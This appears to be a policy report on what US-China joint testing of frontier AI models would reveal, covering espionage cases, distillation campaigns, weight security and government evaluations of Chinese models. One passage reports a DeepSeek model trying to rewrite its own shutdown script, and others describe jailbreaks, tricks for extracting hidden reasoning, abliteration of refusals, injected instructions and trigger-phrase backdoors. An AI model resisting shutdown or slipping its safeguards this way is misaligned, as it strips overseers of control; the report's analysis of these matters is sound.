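When the jury convicted Ding, an FBI official called it the first U.S. conviction for economic espionage involving AI, but since August that conviction no longer stands. Prosecutors had the same trouble with Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese chipmaker they charged in 2018, together with Taiwan's United Microelectronics, over memory-chip secrets. United Microelectronics pleaded guilty to theft in 2020, but a judge later acquitted Fujian Jinhua of economic espionage and conspiracy, as Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* reported. In both cases somebody stole secrets, but the government could not prove the link to Beijing. This does not rule out a link, since a criminal court demands far more certainty than an intelligence analyst does.

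In a case from October 2026 that has not reached a verdict, prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in a conference room that the company's executives used. A judge has kept him in custody after prosecutors cited his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. Those ties are not evidence that the Saudi government wanted the recordings. If the accusation is true, the device could have picked up release dates and plans, which chip designs do not contain and which testers would learn only by accident.

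In the best-known intrusion from outside, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, according to a July 2024 New York Times report. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. The company's executives believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the FBI.

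Nobody stole a model's weights in these cases, but people with permission to use weights have leaked them. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older model. These leaks are directly relevant to the most extensive form of joint testing, in which the host hands over the weights, but have little relevance to tests in which the visitors only send queries.

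Chip smuggling often appears in news stories about theft from AI companies, but a smuggled chip gives its buyer computing power without revealing how an American developer trained its model. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, for example, also mentions that Taiwan has detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation and that the United States has charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China.

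All this evidence concerns what rivals take from American companies and their partners. Outsiders can say much less about what Washington already learns by spying on Chinese laboratories, because the US government does not publish what its spies obtain and China has not prosecuted such thefts in trials that foreigners can follow in comparable detail. If US agencies already had good sources inside those laboratories, a joint test would teach Washington less, and American officials would have good reason to keep quiet about them.

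### How well do the companies protect their secrets?

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* was the first detailed public study of how attackers might steal a model's weights. It lists 38 ways, including hacking, bribing employees and breaking into buildings, and describes five levels of security. A developer at level one can stop amateurs, while one at level five could withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The researchers thought that reaching level five would take years and probably require help from national security agencies.

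The report is more than two years old, and developers have tightened their security since. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection for the weights of its strongest models, intended to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most of its own employees. Anthropic did not intend it to stop state programmes that single out the company, for example by recruiting an insider. It reasoned that the models of the time would not have made such attackers much more dangerous, an argument that would be harder to make for Mythos. Even so, as late as 2025 a leading developer did not promise to keep its weights from a determined Chinese intelligence operation.

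The Ding trial shows how one company's protections worked in practice. Google logged its employees' file transfers, looked for suspicious patterns and said it limited the charged documents to staff who needed them for their work. Ding still copied files for almost a year. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding gave himself away by speaking at a conference to promote his start-up. A trained agent without a start-up to promote might have gone undetected for much longer.

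A developer can restrict and monitor model weights much more tightly than design documents. Many engineers need design documents for their daily work, and a document is small. Very few people need a complete copy of a frontier model's weights, which take up a great deal of storage. RAND's study covered only weights, and Ding took only documents, so neither is much evidence about the security of the other kind of secret.

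### Does existing theft make joint testing harmless?

Theft has clear advantages over joint testing for anyone who wants to catch up. Ding chose what to copy and spent months on it unsupervised. Visiting testers would see only what their hosts had agreed to show them, and the hosts would record every query. An insider in the right department could also copy a developer's own test reports, which would make much of a joint test redundant. If China has such sources in the leading American laboratories, a few weeks of queries would add little, as defenders of joint testing argue.

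The known cases cannot settle whether it does, because they include only the thefts that somebody detected. If many others went undetected, China already knows more than the court records suggest, and a test would add less. But only thefts on the same subjects as the test reduce its value, and nobody can tell which secrets were taken in the undetected ones.

Rough arithmetic shows how much certainty the defence requires. Suppose a joint test of an unreleased American model would be worth 10 units to China if it had no other access to the model, and nothing if it had already stolen the weights. If American officials think there is a 50% chance that China has the weights, China's expected gain from the test is still 5 units. It falls to 1 unit only if they are 90% sure, and in that case the theft would be a more urgent problem than joint testing.

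A country's intent to exploit a joint test does not by itself make the test dangerous. A visiting team that wanted to learn everything would still be limited by the access the hosts gave it, and a sensible host would plan for such a team anyway. Objectors sometimes treat theft as proof of this intent, arguing that a country that steals will exploit every opening it gets. Ding's case is poor evidence for this, since the judge found that he was trying to get rich. The distillation campaigns are better evidence, since American agencies think Beijing probably knew about them.

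A better argument for the objectors is that joint testing carries less legal risk than theft. Each theft count exposed Ding to as much as ten years in prison. He received less than one, but he also lost his job, and his investors are now under sanctions. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of the investors' shares or bonds. A Chinese tester who wrote down what an American model did in an authorised session would face none of these penalties. Her government could pass the notes to Chinese developers, including some who would never steal a document, and they could use the notes openly unless the agreement forbade it.

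Joint tests could also change what China's spies look for. People with access to a leading laboratory are hard to recruit, and China could easily lose the ones it has. If the tests supplied reliable capability scores, Chinese intelligence could have its insiders collect training methods instead of capability information. Contacts between the two testing teams might also help it find new insiders. The United States could gain in the same way from tests of Chinese models, since it too has a limited number of spies.

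Existing theft is therefore a reason to lower the estimated harm from a joint test, but not to zero. The size of the reduction depends on how likely it is that somebody has already taken the same information, and it would shrink as security improved. If American developers reached RAND's fifth security level, China would have fewer other ways to learn about an unreleased model, so an afternoon of authorised queries would be worth more to it than it is today.

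## What can a rival learn by using commercial models?

A rival can buy API access to an American model and, with enough attempts, learn a good deal about what it does well, where it fails and which requests it refuses. The rival will also learn how fast the model answers and what the company charges. That price is a rough ceiling on the running cost, unless the company is selling at a loss. Visiting testers in a supervised session would learn much the same things, so what a rival learns from commercial use overlaps with a joint test far more than what it learns from Ding's stolen chip designs.

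Customers never receive the weights, though, and can learn little about the training data from the answers. They can use only the version the company sells, with its safeguards on, and cannot try the one still in development. Many leading models also write out their reasoning on hard problems before answering, but some companies hide or summarise this reasoning because competitors could train on it.

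### The campaigns against Claude

The same access also makes distillation possible, which can give a rival's model some of the original's skills without the weights or the training data and at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic bans users in China, and the ban extends to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, reports that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, evaded the ban with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and generated more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's response.

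MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these and concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million covered a wider range, including data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. DeepSeek generated only about 150,000, but some were cleverly chosen. It asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and to grade answers against criteria so that the grades could guide the training of another model. It also had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions.

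The companies mostly bought their access from proxy services that resell it. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A company that already has accounts can switch to a new model quickly. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. For a model on general sale, then, a joint test would give such a company a head start of about a day.

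OpenAI and Google reported similar activity that month. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect answers from OpenAI's models and had routed requests through intermediaries to get around its restrictions.

Anthropic later reported larger numbers. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. By September, Anthropic's count for Alibaba had reached 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of almost 3 million in a day, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse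 of AI* (2026). The report describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers since the February announcement. Some did not have to query Claude themselves. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with it, and MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges.

### Denials and doubts

The most prominent dispute was over Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in mid-July and ranked first in a public ranking of models for programming websites. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot on 22 July of building K3 with answers from Claude Fable 5. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who replied that Fable had gone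 public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. Shen also quotes outside experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless".

Xian's dates are a good argument against K3 being mainly a copy of Fable, but they do not rule out a smaller contribution. Fable had also been on sale for some days in June, before the US government had it withdrawn, and developers can add distilled answers in the last stages of training, which take much less time than the whole. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited new model and training designs. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 on other grounds, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance.

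The official evidence on this point is also messy. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI stated that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. In its report from the same month, Anthropic describes Moonshot's campaign in detail but names only the older Opus models as targets, and the one attempt on Fable it recounts was by another company, Zhipu. The agencies may have had evidence that Anthropic did not publish. But they also wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, although neither model was on sale until later in 2025. Such mistakes are a reason not to rely on any single claim in the accusation, though they do not make the whole of it false.

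Beijing rejected all the accusations. On 27 July, China's commerce ministry said that they lacked "any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Its reply, translated as Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), also warned of retaliation if Washington imposed sanctions. The foreign ministry dismissed the September advisory in similar terms. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the ministry addressed none of the details about individual companies, and that none of the companies was publicly known to have addressed them either.

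Many American critics were more bothered by the hypocrisy. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training. On 24 July Nvidia published a letter, also signed by Meta and Microsoft, urging policymakers not to confuse distillation itself with unauthorised access to data. *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (Caixin, 2026) adds that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, which may be why the companies lobbied instead of suing.

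The baseline depends on whether the numbers are roughly right, not on whether distillation is wrong or illegal, because a rival learns just as much from an answer it obtained lawfully. The numbers come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot inspect, and the company has long campaigned for tighter export controls on China. But OpenAI and Google described the same behaviour, and Anthropic matched the timing of MiniMax's requests to that company's public product plans. The evidence that large campaigns took place seems strong, but the exact counts and the effect on any particular Chinese model are much less certain.

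The US government meanwhile moved from complaints towards action. According to a Reuters report summarised by Fudan University, the State Department told its diplomats worldwide to raise the issue with foreign governments. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told US agencies to work with AI companies against malicious distillation. But Fortune (2026) noted later that month that export controls did not cover the practice. Just Security proposes putting the Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist and, if they continue, cutting them off from the US financial system.

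### How large is a joint test by comparison?

A joint test would involve far fewer exchanges than these campaigns. Suppose visiting testers run a model on 10,000 tasks, ten times each. If each run takes one exchange, the test produces 100,000 exchanges, about 0.6% of the 16 million that Anthropic reported in February. That many exchanges would take less than an hour at Alibaba's peak rate.

| Company | Exchanges reported by Anthropic | Period | Size of the illustrative test by comparison |
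|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Before late February 2026 | 67% |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Before late February 2026 | 3% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Before late February 2026 | 0.8% |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 25% |
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 0.07% |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 0.4% |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 3% |
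| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 0.8% |

The comparison depends heavily on which campaign one picks, and also on the kind of test. A model trying to break into a practice network works in many small steps, each of which may be a separate exchange. If each attempt took 50 exchanges, the same test would produce 5 million exchanges, or 31% of the February total.

Even a correct count of exchanges is a poor measure of learning, because the Chinese developers learned very little from some of them. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days in June, but Zhipu used most of them to clean up answers it had already collected. Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and sent back Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training,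 but its customers had chosen the questions, and many were presumably routine.

A rival can also learn a lot from a small number of well-chosen queries. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning before showing it to customers, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. One Chinese developer sent about 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for getting at the full reasoning. That is an eighth of the number of exchanges in the illustrative joint test. Nearly all the tricks failed, but the developer used the few that worked in a much larger campaign. Visitors who found such a trick during a joint test could use it on commercial models afterwards, so the hosts would need to check what the visitors asked as well as how much.

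Nobody has published a good estimate of how much the campaigns helped. The American agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, while Moonshot credits its own designs. Anthropic's research found that far-reaching gains were possible with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. If so, the later millions of exchanges may have added little, and a developer that had already distilled a model would gain little from another 100,000 answers on the same subjects. Just Security concedes that the benefit of a given campaign is hard to measure from outside, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) says the same of the benefit to China's AI sector as a whole.

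People disagree even about how good a distilled model can be. In April the White House asserted that distilled models appear to match the original on selected tests but do not match its full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had recently stopped being consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1.

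The subject of the queries matters more than any of this. A government tester would ask about hacking and biological weapons, where commercial safeguards block many of the answers. Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which Zhipu's employees thought were less well protected. China could not learn how well Fable attacks a power station with its safeguards off from millions of answers about ordinary programming, but it might learn this from a few hundred attempts in a joint test.

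A joint test could also make the answers a rival gets from commercial models more valuable. The American agencies advised companies that suspect distillation to alter their responses subtly, so that the customer unknowingly trains on worse material. Chinese developers already check for such tampering, according to the advisory. If a joint test gave their government answers it had reason to trust, the developers could compare these with the answers from their commercial accounts and throw out the bad data. The hosts could avoid this by keeping the test questions unlike anything a distiller would ask, or by letting the visitors take away scores but no transcripts.

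### Models that are hard or impossible to buy

Restrictions on who may buy a model reduce what a rival can already learn by using it, but some reduce it much more than others. Regional bans have done the least. Anthropic can require suspicious customers to prove their identity and bans those who fail, but when it closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. In May, Anthropic cut off a platform that was giving virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days. Such measures make access more expensive and less reliable, which may matter a good deal to a campaign that needs millions of answers, but a ministry that wants a few thousand can probably still get them.

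Withdrawing a model is more effective while it lasts. The US export-control order of 12 June took Fable 5 off the market until 1 July, so no proxy service could sell access to it for 19 days. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to an October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. A Chinese team that tested either model during its restricted period would have learned things that Chinese customers could not. Much of that advantage would have disappeared once the model went on general sale. For Fable, the lead would have lasted less than three weeks on any subject that the public version answers freely.

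The advantage would last much longer for Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved users. The company has not observed any attempt to distil it or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, but it might have missed one, perhaps made with a login stolen from an approved user. One criminal group got ordinary access to Claude for about three weeks with a key stolen from a company. But Anthropic has a better chance of spotting an intruder when it has few users to watch, and nobody could run 151 million exchanges through a handful of stolen accounts without attracting attention.

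China still knows something about Mythos, because Fable's answers are a fair guide to Mythos on any subject that Fable's safeguards do not block. In its June letter, Anthropic warned senators that distilling commercially available models would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner. But China lacks evidence of what Mythos can do on the blocked subjects, which are the reason Mythos is restricted.

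The more a developer restricts customers' access to a model, the more a rival would learn from a joint test of it. Testing an Opus model on general sale would show China little beyond the answers that safeguards block. Testing Mythos would give China its first direct look at how that model handles the subjects that safeguards block, and if the model were still in development, nearly everything the testers saw would be new to China. American officials could therefore hold a first joint test on a model that has been on sale for months. Both sides would get practice and give away little, though neither would learn of any new danger.

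### What Americans learn from commercial use

Information also flows to the United States, because the company that runs a model can read many of the requests. Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and so learned which skills a Chinese competitor was still working on.

The requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed on were even more revealing. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of a single person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. Another user, at a Chinese technology company, submitted the full specifications and aims of the company's flagship AI programme. Both users believed they were using Chinese models. Anthropic says it shares intelligence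 with the authorities where appropriate, so some of this may have reached the US government.

In a joint test, American hosts would see the Chinese testers' questions, but the testers would choose those questions knowing that Americans would read them. Careless Chinese users of American commercial models probably reveal more, at least about Chinese companies and police forces. They are less likely to reveal what China's own AI testers consider dangerous. Americans would also lose this source if American companies ever managed to keep Chinese users out.

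American testers can buy access to Chinese models too, but they may not be testing the model they paid for. A tester who measured Kimi through Moonshot's paid service could, for some requests, have been measuring Claude. DeepSeek did something similar with selected customers who reached its models through popular programming tools. A joint test on a Chinese company's computers would need a way to confirm which model was answering. Testers who download the weights and run them on their own machines do not have this problem.

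## What do downloadable models and published papers already disclose?

On 8 July 2026, CAISI published a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Beijing company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had released three weeks earlier. The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on servers they controlled, without sending Zhipu a single query. Most leading Chinese models can be examined this way, but the best American ones are closed, so the US government can learn much more about China's leading models from downloads than China can about America's.

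### What a copy of the weights allows

With the weights on its own servers, CAISI could ask GLM-5.2 about nerve agents or American power stations as often as it liked. Zhipu would not learn which questions worried the US government, whereas the hosts of a joint test would.

A government can also train a downloaded model further on secret material. Beijing values this too, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). With the weights, Chinese ministries, banks and military users can run a model offline and adapt it to classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off.

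Removing safeguards is easier with the weights as well. Some safeguards are filters on the developer's servers, which a downloaded copy doesn't include. Others come from training the model to refuse certain requests. A user can undo much of that training with further training or with abliteration, a technique that finds and suppresses the internal activity behind refusals. Removing the filters alone can change a model's behaviour substantially. In a test by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A tester with ordinary API access would have seen only the lower figure.

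Finally, the weights let testers record what happens inside a model while it runs. They can look for signs that it recognises a test, or compare two versions to find out what further training changed. But nobody can yet reliably identify a model's hidden behaviours from its weights. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. A model might write insecure code only when a request contains a particular phrase. American testers with the weights can search for such a flaw for months without finding it, but they would have a much worse chance with only a few days of supervised queries.

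The hardware needed to run a large downloadable model is expensive for an individual but not for a government. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips.

### What American testers found

CAISI has used this access repeatedly. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. That December, CAISI (2025) published an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which included a measure of how far the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points.

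CAISI's May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI 2026) shows why a government would want to run its own tests. DeepSeek reported figures that put the model about level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI found it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks (sets of tasks with a scoring method) before it saw the results, and two of them were not public. A developer can train on the questions in a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, and so get a score that overstates the model's ability.

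To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from the designers of school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI estimates the lag by comparing when American and Chinese models reached the same ability.

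The table combines scores from this evaluation with those in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Test | What the model has to do | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Best American score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% (GPT-5.5) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 74% | 75% | 90% (Mythos Preview) |
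| PortBench (not public) | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 44% | 42% | 80% (Mythos Preview) |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 32% (estimated) | 39% | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks | Not tested | 21% | 57% (Mythos Preview) |

The Chinese models come close on science questions but are far behind on PortBench and in hacking. An official who saw only the science scores might conclude that China had caught up.

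GLM-5.2 was roughly as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Zhipu had not reported any results for hacking or safeguards, so CAISI learned things the developer had not disclosed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added a jailbreak, which is text meant to get a model to ignore its safeguards. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. In another test, CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to trick the model into working for an attacker, but none of the publicly known tricks succeeded.

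CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without removing the refusals it learned in training. A criminal who removed them could get more out of the model, so the results are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse it.

Testers can measure some of a model's cyber capabilities before they have its weights, as they did with Kimi K3. Moonshot put the model on sale on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. On 23 July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, released their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only some of their usual tests because of the way the model was hosted. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% but did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models gained it in about 20. In a simulated company network, K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on average,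 compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tests.

Two allied governments tested a rival's model together within a week of its release, without asking Beijing. The weights would have allowed fuller testing, but the testers did not need them for their main finding, that K3 could break into a small, poorly defended network by itself.

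### What the technical reports reveal

Chinese developers usually publish a technical report with their models, and engineers are the main readers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, describes a design that divides parts of the model into many small networks called experts and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. This saves computing because most of the model is idle while it processes each piece. The report gives the formula for scoring how well each expert suits a piece of text, and explains that some early layers use a fixed rule instead. An engineer at another company could copy both ideas.

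The weights also let outsiders check such claims. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) notes that Moonshot's report on Kimi K3 gives the model's total size and the number of weights it uses at a time, which is 104 billion. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) took the rest of the design from a settings file that comes with the weights. Of K3's 93 layers, 69 keep track of earlier text with a method that uses less memory, and 24 use a more thorough method that needs more. From this the paper calculated that the model needs roughly 22.9 gigabytes of memory to keep track of a million tokens.

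Outsiders can even estimate how much computing went into training, if they know how many weights are active at once and how many tokens the developer trained on. The usual approximation is

training computation ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gave 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations. DeepSeek put the cost of the chip time at $5.6 million and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments, though many news stories treated it as the full cost of developing the model.

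American developers seldom publish the numbers needed for this calculation. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a table of hundreds of models and rates its confidence in its figures. It is confident about the training computation of DeepSeek's R1 but calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and it gives none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Its figure for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a closed Chinese model, is also speculative.

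Chinese companies sometimes publish software that American ones keep secret. *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (崔, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek claims that the system starts to answer very long requests after a median of 277 milliseconds and then produces about 138 tokens a second. Some of the documents Linwei Ding took from Google also concern software that gets more work out of chips. The release also helps Washington judge how well Chinese chips can replace the American ones it restricts. DeepSeek held back several parts, including the software that shares work among many copies of the model.

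### What the developers leave out

Even a generous release leaves out most of what a competitor would need to repeat the work. NVIDIA's page for Kimi K2 Thinking, *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, lists the collection and labelling of the model's training data as "undisclosed". *K2-Horizon* (2026) notes that developers of open-weight models rarely release their data, their intermediate versions or the reasons for their decisions. They also seldom describe failed experiments, which could save a competitor a great deal of computing by showing which ideas to avoid.

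*K2-Horizon* is an exception, since it documents the development of six models from the first stage of training to customer use. The largest ranks first or second on most programming and agent benchmarks when compared with four open-weight models from about the same time, including Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Both China and the United States can therefore study a nearly complete recipe for a model of roughly that quality. A joint test that revealed part of Zhipu's recipe would be worth less to American developers than it would have been before *K2-Horizon* was published.

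American companies publish system cards for their closed models, which focus on abilities, dangers and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire biological weapons. Those with the model's help scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The card also explains why Anthropic added stricter safeguards. It describes the training data only in general terms, such as public web pages and data from contractors, and does not give the model's size or design. A Chinese official planning defences would learn more from such a card than from a typical Chinese technical report, but a Chinese engineer would learn much more from the report.

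CAISI has already revealed a good deal about American models to China through its own publications. To show how far GLM-5.2 lagged behind, it published scores for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with their outer safeguards switched off, which China's testers could not have measured through a commercial account. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, and since that benchmark is public, a Chinese laboratory can run its own models on it and compare. Beijing would therefore learn nothing new from a joint test of Mythos Preview that produced only this score, but it would learn something from the transcripts, which show how the model broke into the software and where it got stuck.

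### How far apart are the models?

Estimates of the gap range from a few months to two years, largely because they compare different things. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whatever their country. It found an average gap of four months for the period from January 2026, up from three in October 2025. More recent results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for hacking and about seven for working out from photos how to assemble IKEA furniture. UK AISI put the hacking gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

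Stanford University's AI Index uses ratings from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (Tao, 2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. The ratings measure which answers people prefer, and someone choosing between two well-written answers may not notice that only one of the models could hack into a power station's computers.

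| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese and US models on public and private tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier US models, overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier US models, hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, overall ability | 4 months |
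| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on UK AISI's 2026 analysis | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Tao, on Stanford's 2026 index | Chinese and US models, users' preferences | 2.7% in ratings |

The overall figures from CAISI and Epoch differ more than one might expect, given that the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese. The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also mentions that private tests may overstate the gap, since the people who run them often rent open-weight models from hosting companies whose copies may work less well than the original. CAISI avoided this problem by hosting the models itself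 and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' own scores.

Some Chinese founders describe a wider gap than any of these tests show. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind because of it, according to Cheung and Wang. But he was describing the resources for future models, while the benchmarks measure existing ones. None of the estimates counts the stronger models that companies keep for internal use.

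For a government preparing its defences, the hacking gap is the most useful of these figures. UK AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Once that time runs out, attackers can use open-weight models with those abilities. Epoch AI used one such model, GLM-5.3, to turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet sent to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

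The range also matters for estimating the harm a leak could do. McGuire's estimate of eight months agrees with CAISI's from May. If the gap is closer to four months, a leak that saved China two months would close half of it rather than a quarter.

### Who learns more from testing a released model?

Washington would learn almost nothing from supervised queries to a downloadable model like GLM-5.2 unless Zhipu's engineers helped draw out its best performance. The engineers have published an instruction for mathematics problems, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it. They may know other techniques that they have not published, but American testers have plenty of time to look for their own.

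Speed is a more plausible benefit. CAISI took three weeks to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends that the Commerce Department assess major Chinese releases within 72 hours. A Chinese developer could help CAISI meet such a deadline by answering technical questions, and would lose little by doing so.

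Beijing would gain more from the equivalent test of an American model, because it could see a closed model work without its outer safeguards. No commercial account offers that access. Chinese testers can download some American models, but these have been weaker than the best closed ones. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released on 5 August 2025, scores 141 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5, released two days later, scores 150. That difference is slightly larger than the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models in 2026.

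Chinese organisations already test closed American models. Concordia has included them in its public monitoring of AI risks since 2025, and DeepSeek now compares its new models with the best closed ones available through an API. But these testers cannot look inside the models, and they depend on access that American companies are trying to deny to users in China.

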